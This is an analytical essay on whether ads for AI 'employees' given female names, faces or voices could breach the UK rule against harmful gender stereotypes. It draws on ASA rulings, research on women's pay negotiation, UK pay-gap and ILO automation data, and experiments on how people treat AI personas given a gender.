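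EverAI said that "control her" meant customising a fictional character through menus. It argued that the ad contained no sexualised imagery and offered many personalities, with the attentive one only an example. It also said it advertised the same product to people of every gender and sexual orientation. The ASA recognised that the character was artificial but thought people would see her as an idealised romantic partner. The ad reinforced the stereotype that women should be "submissive and compliant to men's needs" by presenting control, constant availability and compliance as good qualities in such a partner. The ASA found that the ad was likely to cause harm and serious and widespread offence.

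So an ad can stereotype women through the behaviour it gives an AI character, as well as through her body. The ruling does not settle how this applies when the character is an employee. Candy AI was selling a substitute for a girlfriend, the ad openly referred to control, and the ASA also found that it reduced women to objects for the user's gratification. Employers, unlike partners, are entitled to give instructions, and an ad that promises software will follow them does not necessarily imply anything about women.

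### Three invented ads

The three ads below are invented to test the rule, and none of them is a description of the Narwhal Labs campaign.

The first ad shows only a company logo and the words "Our AI employee never asks for a raise." It gives the AI no name, face, voice or pronoun. A complaint under rule 4.9 would be weak, because the ad does not depict anyone of either gender. If the software is sold as a receptionist, the complainant could argue that readers will picture a woman. But in the PeoplePerHour case, the ASA read gender into a neutral sentence because it followed one containing "girl boss", and this ad has nothing similar. Some workers might still find the ad insulting. Rule 4.1 would cover that, though employees are not among the groups, such as women or disabled people, that advertisers must take particular care not to offend.

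The second ad shows a smiling young woman and reads "Meet Joanne, your new AI employee. She never asks for a raise." A stereotyping complaint is arguable here because Joanne is presented as a woman and the ad promotes her for how she behaves. The link with women is weaker if she is one of several personas, including a man called Martin who never asks for a raise either, and stronger if she is a personal assistant to a male boss or the ad calls her a girl. The advertiser may also have had an ordinary reason for choosing a woman. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mention that a radio ad may use a female voice simply to help listeners tell the characters apart.

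In the third ad, Joanne sits at a tidy desk while three human women queue outside the manager's office, looking cross. One wants more money and another wants to leave early to collect her child. The caption reads "Joanne never asks." This ad is the most vulnerable of the three, but not because of the Volkswagen ruling, which concerned a contrast between men and women, since everyone in this ad is female. Nor can it be read as suggesting that women never ask for raises, because it shows a woman asking for one.

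The ad's weakness is that it presents the compliant woman as the ideal and the others as a nuisance. This resembles CAP's example of an ad that mocks people for not conforming to expectations of their gender. The mother in the queue adds a stereotype about maternity, which can make the first one worse. Replacing the three women with three men would remove the mockery of women, but the ad would then contrast demanding men with an obliging woman, and the Volkswagen ruling would become directly relevant. A queue of both men and women would be safer than an all-female or all-male one.

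### The case against the second ad, and the advertiser's replies

The second ad is the hardest to judge, because it has a female persona but neither a contrast nor an open insult. A complaint that it breaks rule 4.9 depends on four claims:

1. People will see Joanne as a representation of a woman.
2. Not asking for a raise fits a stereotype of women.
3. The ad suggests that this behaviour belongs to women, or that it makes a woman a better employee.
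4. That suggestion is likely to cause harm, or serious or widespread offence.

The advertiser could answer the first claim by saying that everybody knows Joanne is software and that the joke depends on this. That defence looks weak after EverAI, where the ASA accepted that people knew the girlfriend was artificial but still treated her as a representation of a female partner. The defence would be stronger if Joanne were visibly a machine and had nothing female about her except the name. Experiments can partly answer how readily people treat such software as a woman.

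The advertiser has a stronger reply on the stereotype itself. Joanne does not ask for money because programs do not need any, and the same would be true of Martin. The stereotypes the ASA identified in these rulings include women doing the cleaning, assisting men, lacking authority in business and submitting to men's wishes, but none is specifically about pay. The complainant could cite research on pay negotiation, or could describe the stereotype more broadly as compliance. The broader version is easier to establish, since the ASA has already condemned it, but it fits the ad less well because somebody who never asks for a raise may not be compliant in other ways.

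The disagreement is sharpest over what the ad suggests about women. The advertiser would say it is comparing software with employees in general, most obviously on cost. CAP allows ads to show only one gender, and showing one woman with a trait does not imply that all women have it or that men lack it. Similar reasoning about the character Colin helped Foster's.

The complainant would answer that Joanne, unlike Colin, is being sold on her behaviour. In the EverAI case, the ASA asked which qualities the ad presented as desirable in a woman, rather than applying the three tests about what is unique to one gender. If it took the same approach to Joanne, the advertiser could not defend the ad by showing that men can be compliant too. But "She never asks for a raise" is much milder than "She will do anything for you". Without other cues in the ad, it seems at least as natural to read the line as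 a claim about the price of software as a description of the ideal woman.

The advertiser could argue that the ad is harmless because one joke aimed at managers will not stop any woman from asking for more money. That may well be true, but past rulings suggest the defence is unlikely to succeed. PeoplePerHour's poster was also aimed at people running businesses. In its rulings on PeoplePerHour, JML, Volkswagen and Philadelphia, the ASA cited no evidence about how the particular ad had affected anyone. It decided that the ad reinforced a harmful stereotype and concluded from this that harm was likely, relying on general evidence about stereotypes. One can fairly object that requiring harm to be "likely" then adds little to the rule. But as the ASA applies it, an advertiser that loses the argument about what its ad suggests will probably lose the argument about harm too.

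The advertiser has a stronger defence on offence than on harm. It could argue that the audience was specialist and the joke mild, and cite CAP's acceptance that an ad can be distasteful without breaking the rules. But that defence would fail if the ASA found that the ad was likely to cause harm, because either harm or offence is enough for a breach.

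## Pay rises, automation and why the message may fall on women

A complaint about an AI employee with a woman's name and face is stronger if people already believe that working women do not ask for more money. Many Americans do believe this, though surveys of what women have done mostly contradict it.

The belief may be that women ask for raises less often than men, or that women should not ask. An ad that praises a female persona for never asking is closer to the second belief, because it treats not asking as a merit. Most of the research tests whether women ask less often.

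### Where "women don't ask" comes from

In 2003 the economist Linda Babcock and the writer Sara Laschever published *Women Don't Ask*, a popular book about negotiation. They wanted to help women, reasoning that if men earn more partly because they ask more often, women can narrow the gap by asking. Executives such as Sheryl Sandberg later gave similar advice, and the book also influenced academics. In *Now, Women Do Ask*, Kray, Kennedy and Lee counted 2,109 citations of it on Google Scholar in May 2023, more than for any other result in a search for "gender" and "negotiation". But the paper also cites research from 2018 in which messages urging women to "lean in" led people to hold women more responsible for inequality.

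The best-known experimental support came from a 2007 paper that Babcock co-wrote. Students did a task after hearing that the payment varied within a range, and an experimenter then offered each of them the lowest amount. Women asked for more less often than men did. But the experimenter sat face to face with each student, knew the student's gender and also judged whether the student had asked. Kray and colleagues point out that the experimenters' expectations could have affected the students' behaviour. The effect in one of the paper's studies was also six times the average in a 2018 meta-analysis, which combined the results of many studies. Kray and colleagues knew of only one replication, and it found no difference between men and women.

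Some contrary evidence predates the book. Gerhart and Rynes found in 1991 that male and female MBA graduates were equally likely to negotiate. The graduates' results depended on whether they had other offers and how good the employer's first offer was.

### What people guess and what women report

Kray and colleagues first measured the belief. They asked 296 people, chosen to represent the US adult population, to guess what percentage of the women and men who graduated from an MBA programme had negotiated their job offers, and paid them a bonus for each guess within five percentage points of the truth. On average, they guessed 47% of women and 64% of men.

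The researchers then checked the answers that 990 students had given when they left the programme between 2015 and 2019. Among these graduates, 54% of the women and 44% of the men said they had negotiated, so the guesses were 7 points too low for women and 20 points too high for men.

A survey of the same school's alumni is closer to the joke about AI employees, because it covers raises rather than job offers. In autumn 2019, 1,939 alumni reported their pay and what they had done about it at their current employer. Overall, women again reported asking more than men did. Of the seven events the survey listed, such as winning a promotion or getting more money without asking, only one differed significantly between men and women. Women were more likely to have tried to negotiate better pay and failed.

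These women earned about 22% less than the men. The gap was effectively unchanged, at 23%, after the researchers took asking into account, though it should have shrunk if it existed because women did not ask. Alumni of either gender who asked earned about 7% more than those who did not, so Kray and colleagues still encourage everyone to ask.

The researchers also tested whether women ask for less than men, using a negotiation exercise with another 445 MBAs. Men requested an average salary of $116,052 and women $118,673. The differences in the salaries, bonuses and shares they requested were not statistically significant.

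All of this comes from one leading US business school, where students study negotiation and expect to use it, so a receptionist may behave differently. The surveys also rely on people's own accounts, and two people might describe the same conversation with a manager differently. Most of the graduating students responded (79%), but only 22% of the alumni did, and people with a grievance about pay may have been keener to answer. The researchers did not adjust for industry or type of job. They found that asking did not account for the gap in this group, but could not identify what did.

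To look beyond the school, the researchers returned to nine surveys, published between 1982 and 2015, in which 5,108 people had said whether they negotiated their salary. A meta-analysis that treated each survey as a separate estimate showed no difference between men and women. When the researchers put all the respondents into a single analysis, women's odds of having negotiated were 29% higher than men's. Because the result depends so much on the method, it is safer to conclude that the old gap has closed than that women now ask more. The trend over time is more consistent. After adding their own data, the researchers estimate that men's lead disappeared around 1994 and that women moved ahead from about 2007.

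The full 2018 meta-analysis, which also includes laboratory tasks and imagined scenarios, still shows men negotiating slightly more than women. Kray and colleagues have a reasonable case for preferring reports of real salary negotiations, but these reports come from far fewer studies.

Evidence from ordinary workplaces supports them. *Do Women Ask?* (Artz, Goodall and Oswald, 2018) used an Australian survey from 2013–14 that linked employees' answers to information from their employers. The survey covered 4,600 people in about 800 workplaces, according to the Miami Herald. Men and women asked for raises and promotions equally often, but among comparable workers who asked, men got a pay rise 20% of the time and women 16%.

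The working-paper version, *Do Women Ask?* (2016), finds that women ask for pay rises as often as men only after accounting for hours of work, which matters because more women work part-time. The paper rejects the idea that women keep quiet to protect their relationships at work. Younger women who asked succeeded as often as younger men. Employers' attitudes may be changing, or the disadvantage may appear only later in a career, but a single survey cannot show which.

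### What the belief does

Repeating an outdated belief can still cause harm, and CAP had this kind of harm in mind when it wrote rule 4.9. Kray and colleagues looked for such harm in two further studies.

In one study, 449 US adults with degrees and management experience explained in their own words why women earn less. Only 15% mentioned negotiation or assertiveness, while 64% mentioned unfair treatment and 47% mentioned differences in factors such as hours and experience. The belief that women don't ask is therefore widespread, but most people don't give it as their first explanation.

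Participants also divided responsibility for the pay gap between choice, unfairness and negotiation. Those who gave more weight to negotiation were more likely to agree that society treats men and women fairly. The link with views on pay-equity law was weaker. Participants read part of a US bill that would stop employers using people's past pay to set their new salaries. Those who blamed negotiation for the gap among MBA graduates supported the bill slightly less, but blaming it for the gap in the general population was not significantly related to support. These correlations don't show that blaming negotiation changes people's views. People who already think the world is fair may find it comfortable to believe that women simply fail to ask for more pay.

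The other study was an experiment, so it gives stronger evidence about cause. The researchers showed some participants the message that women don't ask, which increased gender stereotyping, even about qualities unrelated to negotiation.

Of this research, the experiment comes closest to showing how an ad could cause harm. A complainant could cite it to argue that a small remark about women and money affects how people see women more generally. But the participants read a direct claim about women. Even beside a woman's face, "Never asks for a raise" makes such a claim only if the reader connects the two, and the experiment did not test whether readers do.

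### The UK pay gap

The official pay survey for 2026 covers April, the month of the complaints about Narwhal Labs. Women working full-time earned 6.8% less per hour than men that month, and the gap among all employees was 12.3%, according to the Resolution Foundation's *Low pay has stopped falling for the first time in 15 years*. The payroll software company Ciphr (2026) puts full-time hourly pay at £21.51 for men and £20.05 for women. For April 2025, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) first published gaps of 6.9% for full-time workers and 12.8% for all employees, and later revised them to 7.2% and 13.0%.

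The ONS measures the gender pay gap by comparing men's and women's median hourly pay, excluding overtime. The gap is larger among all employees than among full-time employees because part-time jobs pay less per hour and women hold more of them. In 2025, about 84% of male employees worked full-time, compared with about 60% of women. Among part-time employees, women earned slightly more per hour than men.

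The official method may understate the pay gap by about one percentage point, according to research reported by Euronews (2025). Even an accurate figure would not show whether employers pay women less for the same work, because the ONS compares people across all jobs, whatever their skills and experience.

The gap also grows with age. In 2025 it was 0.9% for full-time workers aged 22 to 29 and 12.5% for those aged 50 to 59. The ONS suggests that motherhood may be part of the reason. Pay rises could matter too, since someone who misses one at 30 starts from a lower salary at every later review, but the official figures do not record who asked for one. The main surveys on asking for pay rises come from the United States and Australia, so applying them to Britain assumes that British workplaces are similar.

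Ciphr calculates that women working full-time as personal assistants and secretaries earn 7% more than men in those jobs, while female office managers earn 18.3% less than male ones. A joke about an AI secretary's pay would therefore refer to one of the few jobs where women earn more than men on average. Women might still take it badly, because they know about the national pay gap and few people know the figures for a single occupation.

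### Jobs exposed to generative AI

Critics could also object to what the software might do to women's jobs. The main international evidence comes from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. It estimates how far the tasks in each occupation could be taken over by generative AI, software that produces text, images, code or summaries on request.

The ILO worked with Poland's National Research Institute on its 2025 estimates. According to UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025), the researchers used nearly 30,000 job descriptions, worker surveys, expert reviews and AI models to judge which occupations AI could change most. They then estimated how many people work in those occupations. In high-income countries, the jobs at highest risk of automation made up 9.6% of women's employment and, as Fortune (2025) reported, 3.5% of men's.

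The difference arises mostly because so many women do clerical work, such as entering data, formatting documents and arranging meetings. The ILO returned to the subject in March 2026 with a brief on gender. It used data from 84 countries, according to OHS Reps' *ILO Report*, and covered 436 occupations, of which 7news reports that 82 were female-dominated. The two sets of results count different things:

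| Year | What the ILO counted | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Share of employment in highest-risk jobs, high-income countries | 9.6% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | Share of employment in highest-risk jobs, worldwide | 4.7% | 2.4% |
| 2026 | Share of female- or male-dominated occupations with any exposure | 29% | 16% |
| 2026 | Share of female- or male-dominated occupations with the highest exposure | 16% | 3% |

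The 2026 percentages are shares of occupations, so an occupation that employs millions counts the same as one that employs a few thousand. The rise from 9.6% to 16% does not mean the danger to women grew by two-thirds in a year. The 16% represents about 13 occupations, and the ILO's examples of vulnerable roles include secretaries, receptionists and payroll clerks. The brief also lists the United Kingdom among the economies where more than 40% of women's employment has some exposure to generative AI, a much broader category than the highest-risk jobs.

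Exposure means that AI could do some of a job's tasks. Somebody loses the job only if an employer buys the software, it works well enough, and the employer cuts staff instead of giving them other work. The ILO's researchers wrote in 2025 that few jobs consist entirely of tasks AI could automate, and they expected most affected jobs to change rather than disappear. Artisan's later account of its own sales software is consistent with this. But the 2025 estimates may understate what employers can now automate, because agents have since become much better at doing whole pieces of work.

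In both years the ILO was concerned about the quality of the jobs that remain. UN News lists the dangers of partial automation as fewer responsibilities, more insecurity and stagnating wages. The 2026 brief adds heavier workloads and closer monitoring, but also says well-designed AI could improve work and make it easier to combine with family life.

### Whether the joke is about everyone

The research gives more support than one might expect to the advertiser's reply that the joke is about employees in general. The Americans who guessed how MBA graduates behaved thought that men negotiated more, so a reader who imagines a tiresome employee asking for a raise has some reason to imagine a man. Without a persona, the slogan mocks men at least as much as women.

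A female persona weakens the reply. If people expect men to ask for pay rises and women to keep quiet, a woman who never asks fits that expectation. The ad presents her silence, a habit that supposedly costs women money, as a reason for employers to prefer her.

A complainant might also say that the ad insults women who do ask for pay rises. If the belief is about how women should behave, this is consistent with the objection that the ad relies on women keeping quiet, because women can ask as often as men and still meet disapproval for it. Kray and colleagues cite 2007 research by Bowles, Babcock and Lai on the backlash against women who negotiate. An ad that presents a silent woman as the ideal employee would endorse that disapproval. But Kray and colleagues note that nobody had shown that the backlash makes women negotiate less, and the surveys suggest that many women ask anyway.

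The argument from automation depends on which job the software is supposed to do. According to Ciphr, women hold only 34% of full-time UK jobs in sales accounts and business development but about 66% of those in the main general administrative category, so an ad for an AI receptionist who never asks for a raise would threaten mostly women. AI agents also write software, and men hold 83% of programming jobs, so the same ad for an AI programmer would threaten mostly men.

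Men also hold some of the jobs at highest risk. If equal numbers of men and women were employed in high-income countries, the ILO's 2025 percentages would mean that women held about 73% of those jobs. The real share is somewhat lower because more men than women are employed. An unequal effect on jobs would not be enough to breach rule 4.9, since software that replaced thousands of female clerks could be advertised without portraying anyone.

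The claim that the message falls on women is more convincing as a point about bargaining. A clerk is in a weaker position to ask for a pay rise if her employer could buy software that never needs one, even if the software can do only half her job. The same is true of male clerks, but most clerks are women.

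## How people treat software presented as a woman

The case against the invented ad for Joanne began with the claim that people will see her as representing a woman. In the EverAI ruling, the ASA relied on its own judgement to accept a similar claim about an AI girlfriend. Psychologists and economists have tested how people respond to software with a gender, and their results mostly support the claim, but it is harder to establish what those responses mean for real women.

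### How software acquires a gender

A gendered name is enough to change how people feel about a product. Columbia Business School's *Hey Siri, I Love You* describes experiments in which Mason and Martin asked people how attached they felt to a self-driving car called Iris, Jasper or the genderless Miuu. Across their studies, people preferred products with a gender because it made them seem more human. Race and age did not have that effect. A company therefore has an ordinary commercial reason to call its sales software Ava.

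In *Humanization of Virtual Assistants and Delegation Choices*, Yang, Palma and Drichoutis (2023) named a virtual assistant Jennifer, named it Charles or left it unnamed. Participants saw Jennifer as more female than male, and Charles as the reverse.

*Does Siri Have a Soul?* (2020) argues that giving a device a voice means giving it a gender, because listeners apply the stereotypes they would apply to a person. Some designers have tried a "genderless" voice, but *Alexa, Google, Siri* (2021) cites research in which people heard even ambiguous voices as male or female.

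A chatbot's job can also suggest a gender. *How Can I Help You?* (Pinelli, Sarda and Bry, 2023) found that people expected a chatbot with no stated gender to be more feminine in stereotypically female situations and more masculine in stereotypically male ones. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025) cites a study in which people typically took ChatGPT to be male, unless the researchers emphasised abilities such as emotional support.

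These findings support the objection that readers will picture a woman even when an ad for an AI receptionist shows only a logo. The advertiser could reply that readers imagined the woman themselves, but an advertiser that names its receptionist Joanne could not say this.

### Assistants that were female by default

Most of the well-known voice assistants of the 2010s had a female voice by default, a female-sounding name or both. *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice* (Ross, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) describes the assistants' character as a stereotypical "secretary". In 2017 journalists insulted and propositioned the assistants and found that they tended to answer coyly or submissively.

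UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, took up the criticism in *I'd Blush if I Could* (2019), a report for the EQUALS partnership. The title was Siri's reply to a user who called it a bitch. Apple had made the reply flatter by the time the report appeared, but UNESCO considered Siri as submissive as it had been at its release in 2011.

UNESCO's main objection, according to MIT Technology Review's *Female voice assistants fuel damaging gender stereotypes, says UN study*, was that young-sounding female assistants that do chores on command present women as docile helpers without any agency. UNESCO asked companies to stop making assistants female by default. In Live Science's *'The problem isn't just Siri or Alexa'*, the law scholar Ramona Vijeyarasa contrasts these assistants with IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for helping doctors, which launched in 2015 with a male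 voice.

The usual defence is that most people prefer a woman's voice (Blakemore, 2024, *Why do so many virtual assistants have female voices?*). This preference explains the companies' choice but does not answer the criticism, since people may like a woman's voice in this role because they expect women to be the helpers. The companies did make some concessions. Amazon told developers that Alexa has no gender, and in 2021 Apple stopped giving Siri a female voice by default (Lima and Morisseau, 2025, *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*).

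The criticism applies again, and more strongly, to an AI employee, because an AI receptionist is sold as a substitute for a human one. Siri resembled a secretary only loosely, since it mostly set timers and checked the weather, and few of its users would otherwise have hired anyone.

### An experiment on cooperation

The most direct evidence on whether a gender label changes people's behaviour comes from Bazazi and colleagues, who used a standard game, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose at the same time, without consulting each other, whether to cooperate or defect. In this version, each player got 70 points if both cooperated and 30 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 100 and the cooperator got the lowest score possible. The pair does best if both cooperate, but each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does.

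In July 2023 the researchers recruited 402 people in the UK, 223 women and 179 men, and paid them a bonus that depended on their points. After two practice rounds, each person played once with each of eight partners. A label described each partner as a human or an AI bot, and as male, female, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. The researchers told participants that the bots had learned the game from people and from one another, and had then chosen a gender. The partners did not exist, and a computer picked their moves at random.

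To tell whether players defected out of greed or fear, the researchers also asked participants to predict each partner's move. Someone who defects while expecting cooperation is exploiting the partner, and someone who defects while expecting defection is showing distrust.

Participants cooperated with 58.6% of female partners and 39.7% of male partners, counting humans and AI together. The table gives separate figures for human and AI partners, along with the share of defections explained by exploitation.

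| Partner's label | Cooperation with humans | Cooperation with AI | Exploitation as share of defections, humans and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 62.2% | 55.0% | 48.6% |
| Non-binary | 52.5% | 47.5% | 44.8% |
| No gender | 49.0% | 48.5% | 36.7% |
| Male | 39.1% | 40.3% | 18.4% |

Overall, people cooperated about as often with AI as with humans. But when they defected, exploitation was the motive in 41.1% of cases against AI and 29.9% against humans. This motive was most common against female-labelled AI, the result most relevant to a persona such as Joanne.

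Participants cooperated most with female partners, but they also exploited about 20% of them, compared with 11% of male partners. They expected about 73% of female partners to cooperate, but only 40% of male ones. The published percentages imply that when participants expected cooperation, they defected about 28% of the time, whether the partner was female or male. The female label made them trust the partner more often, which gave them more opportunities to take advantage, but it did not make them more willing to betray a partner they trusted.

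That is still a gender bias, and it is relevant to the joke about pay rises. People assumed that a partner labelled female would be accommodating, and some took advantage of that. But only the treatment of male partners differed statistically from the rest. Participants treated female, non-binary and genderless partners much alike, so removing Joanne's gender might change how people treat her less than making her male would.

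The difference in cooperation between female humans and female AI is also less certain than it looks. Female was the only one of the four labels with a significant gap between humans and AI, and a test across all the labels did not show that the pattern of cooperation differed between the two. Men accounted for most of the extra exploitation of AI. They cooperated with 47.9% of human partners and 42.7% of AI partners, whereas women treated the two almost alike.

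The setting differed from an office. Participants saw only an icon and a few words, with no name, face or voice, and met each partner once. They and their partners were also equals, whereas an AI employee has no move of its own to make, and its user is supposed to benefit from its work without giving anything back. Taking points from a bot harms nobody, so some participants may have exploited the AI partners because they saw no reason not to.

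Cui and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender bias in perception of human managers extends to AI managers*, studied a setting closer to a workplace. They assigned teams of three to a human or AI manager presented as male, female or neither, and found gender bias in how people perceived both kinds of manager. However, the AI in their study was a manager, whereas AI employees are advertised as subordinates.

### How users and listeners respond to a persona

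*Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023) reports an experiment in which men interrupted faulty voice assistants more often than women did, whether the voice was feminine, masculine or ambiguous. The assistant's apparent gender may matter more for sexual remarks. Vijeyarasa cites a 2023 experiment in which 18% of interactions with a female-looking agent focused on sex, compared with 10% for a male-looking one and 2% for a robot with no gender.

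In a 2026 study, Ross and colleagues played clips of ten popular synthetic voices, five female and five male, to 120 listeners in the United States and Canada. The voices came from ElevenLabs, a company that sells them. Six were flirtatious characters, such as "The Parisian temptress" and "The velvet rogue", and four were informative ones, such as a news anchor. Listeners chose three adjectives for each clip from a list of 36.

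Listeners more often described the female voices with submissive and sexual words, and the male voices with dominant and positive ones. The script explained only part of this. When the flirtatious voices read ElevenLabs' own suggestive lines, 57% of the adjectives for the female voices were sexual, against 46% for the male ones. When the same voices read a neutral passage, the figures fell to 36% and 18%, a proportionally smaller drop for the female voices. The instructions used to generate the voices may be one reason, because those for all three flirtatious female voices included the word "breathy".

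An advertiser could therefore write a neutral script for a female persona and still convey submissiveness through her voice. But six of the ten voices were designed to sound flirtatious, and a company selling an AI receptionist would presumably choose a voice closer to the news anchor's.

Hackney, Zangari and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions*, tested whether people can hear a personality in a voice alone. They made four synthetic voices from recordings of an introverted and an extroverted speaker of each gender. Each of 388 students at a US university listened to two voices of the same gender reading the same passage for nearly five minutes and rated how extroverted each sounded.

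The students could tell the introverted woman from the extroverted one, but they rated the two men much the same. This may be because people pay more attention to personality in women's voices, but the experiment cannot establish that, because it used only one voice of each type and the introverted man had a noticeable Southern accent. The students were also mostly young men from a single computing course. At most, the results suggest that some female voices convey a personality through sound alone, which matters to a company deciding how its AI employee should sound.

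### The designers' dilemma

Offering customers a choice of voices is not an easy way for a company to avoid the secretary stereotype, as a case in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (Brennan and Cheong, 2026) shows. Brennan and Cheong's team had built an agent to help run live events and had given it a male voice. A faculty member asked whether users could have a female voice instead.

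The team saw that if the two versions behaved identically, customers could choose between them only by the gender they wanted in that role. A setting meant to offer equality could end up recording customers' stereotypes. It could also mislead customers, since people may think a female voice sounds more or less competent than a male one even when the same software produces both.

Brennan and Cheong proposed making any second agent a separate character with its own personality, so that customers would choose between ways of behaving. But if the designers write the female character as warmer and more deferential, they build the stereotype into the product. They might also make it less reliable, because research that Brennan and Cheong cite found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more likely to flatter.

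One suggested test is to keep an agent's instructions the same, change only a cue to its gender, and check whether its behaviour changes. This would reveal a stereotype in the software without any human participants, but it would miss stereotypes among customers, who may still hear obedience in a female voice that says exactly what the male voice says.

Both options have equivalents in advertising. Giving Joanne and Martin the same slogan weakens a complaint under rule 4.9, even if most customers then pick Joanne. Giving them different personalities risks a contrast like the one in the Volkswagen ad. Leaving out the persona avoids both problems but loses the attachment that Mason and Martin found.

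### Whether the treatment carries over to women

If people do take advantage of female-labelled AI more than other AI, this hurts nobody unless it affects how they treat other people. Critics often assume that it does. Vijeyarasa argues that assistants teach users that commanding and insulting "her" is acceptable, and warns that users could behave the same way offline.

*Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* distinguishes two possible effects of shouting at a chatbot: relief, which leaves the person calmer with people, and practice, which makes them more likely to shout at people. It suggests that the evidence so far favours practice.

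Two sets of experiments support them in part. In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024) had participants spend two and a half minutes writing a funny caption with a partner. The partner was always the model GPT-4, but some participants knew it was an AI and the others thought it was a person called Alex. Participants then rated a caption supposedly written by somebody else. Those who knew they had worked with an AI gave it lower marks in both experiments, which had 500 and 526 participants. The effect was small, and the researchers measured it immediately, so it may not last.

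Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, ran two experiments in which 4,171 Americans played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Participants played ten rounds with a partner they believed to be a bot or a person, then ten with a real person. Those who had started with a bot had lower odds of cooperating with the real person, by 52% in the first experiment and 26% in the second. The second figure is more reliable, because in the first experiment people who had just played a bot were more likely to suspect that their next partner was one too.

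One of their results counts against the idea that obedient software teaches people to exploit others. Participants whose first partner had always cooperated were more cooperative with the next person than those whose first partner had played at random, whether the first partner was presented as a bot or a human. In the second experiment, this benefit faded within a few rounds. Participants did exploit obedient partners more when those partners were presented as bots, but a bot's obedience did not lead them to treat the next person worse.

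Neither team varied the gender of the AI. They found that dealing with bots can make people slightly harsher or less cooperative towards others in general. The findings would support the critics' argument only if the effect were worse for women than for others after people had used a female persona.

Yang and colleagues tested something close to that. Their 637 participants played a card game in which a virtual assistant could search for a prize for them. The assistant was called Jennifer, called Charles or given no name, and it succeeded either 60% or 80% of the time. Participants then chose one of four human assistants, two with women's names and two with men's, for another ten rounds. They knew that all four were equally good.

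More than 60% of participants picked a woman whichever virtual assistant they had used, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Among female participants, 73.1% chose a woman after using a poorly performing assistant named Charles, compared with 52.5% after using a poorly performing one named Jennifer. The researchers interpret this mainly as a mild effect against men. Male participants showed no significant spillover.

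An earlier experiment by the same team was less reassuring. Every participant used a good and a poor assistant, in random order, and then took a test of whether they associated pleasant words more with women or with men. Starting with the good Jennifer instead of the poor one raised the chance of a result favouring women by about 46 percentage points. If that is right, a badly performing AI employee with a woman's name could damage people's opinion of women. But the effect was almost as large with an assistant that had no gender, so the name may not have been the cause.

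None of this evidence covers the abuse that worries critics most. Lima and Morisseau found little evidence that people who insult female-voiced assistants go on to treat women the same way. Technology companies do not release users' conversations, so researchers cannot establish how common the insults are. Lima and Morisseau also cite a study in which people who abused robots were more abusive on Twitter in general. That study's researchers attributed this to the people's antisocial tendencies. Such people would presumably behave badly whatever voice the software had.

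They also object to treating an insult to Alexa as an insult to a woman, because the comparison can trivialise what women experience and lets companies take credit for reprogramming a chatbot while women in their own offices still face sexism. This is a fair point about priorities, though a company could do something about both.

Lima and Morisseau accept that sexism towards AI can cause harm when other people witness it. Those people may hear the remarks as comments about real women, and may take them as normal or as a shared joke. Somebody who abuses an assistant alone is not telling anyone how to regard women. Lima and Morisseau cite research from 2013 in which men who were already hostile to women became more willing to justify inequality after hearing sexist jokes. Neutral jokes and serious sexist statements did not have that effect.

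This argument applies better to advertising than the one about users' habits does. Most people who see an ad for an AI receptionist will never give it an order, so they won't form habits that could carry over to women. They will, however, see a company joking in public about what makes a good female employee. If the ad harms women, that joke is a more likely cause than anything customers later say to the software.
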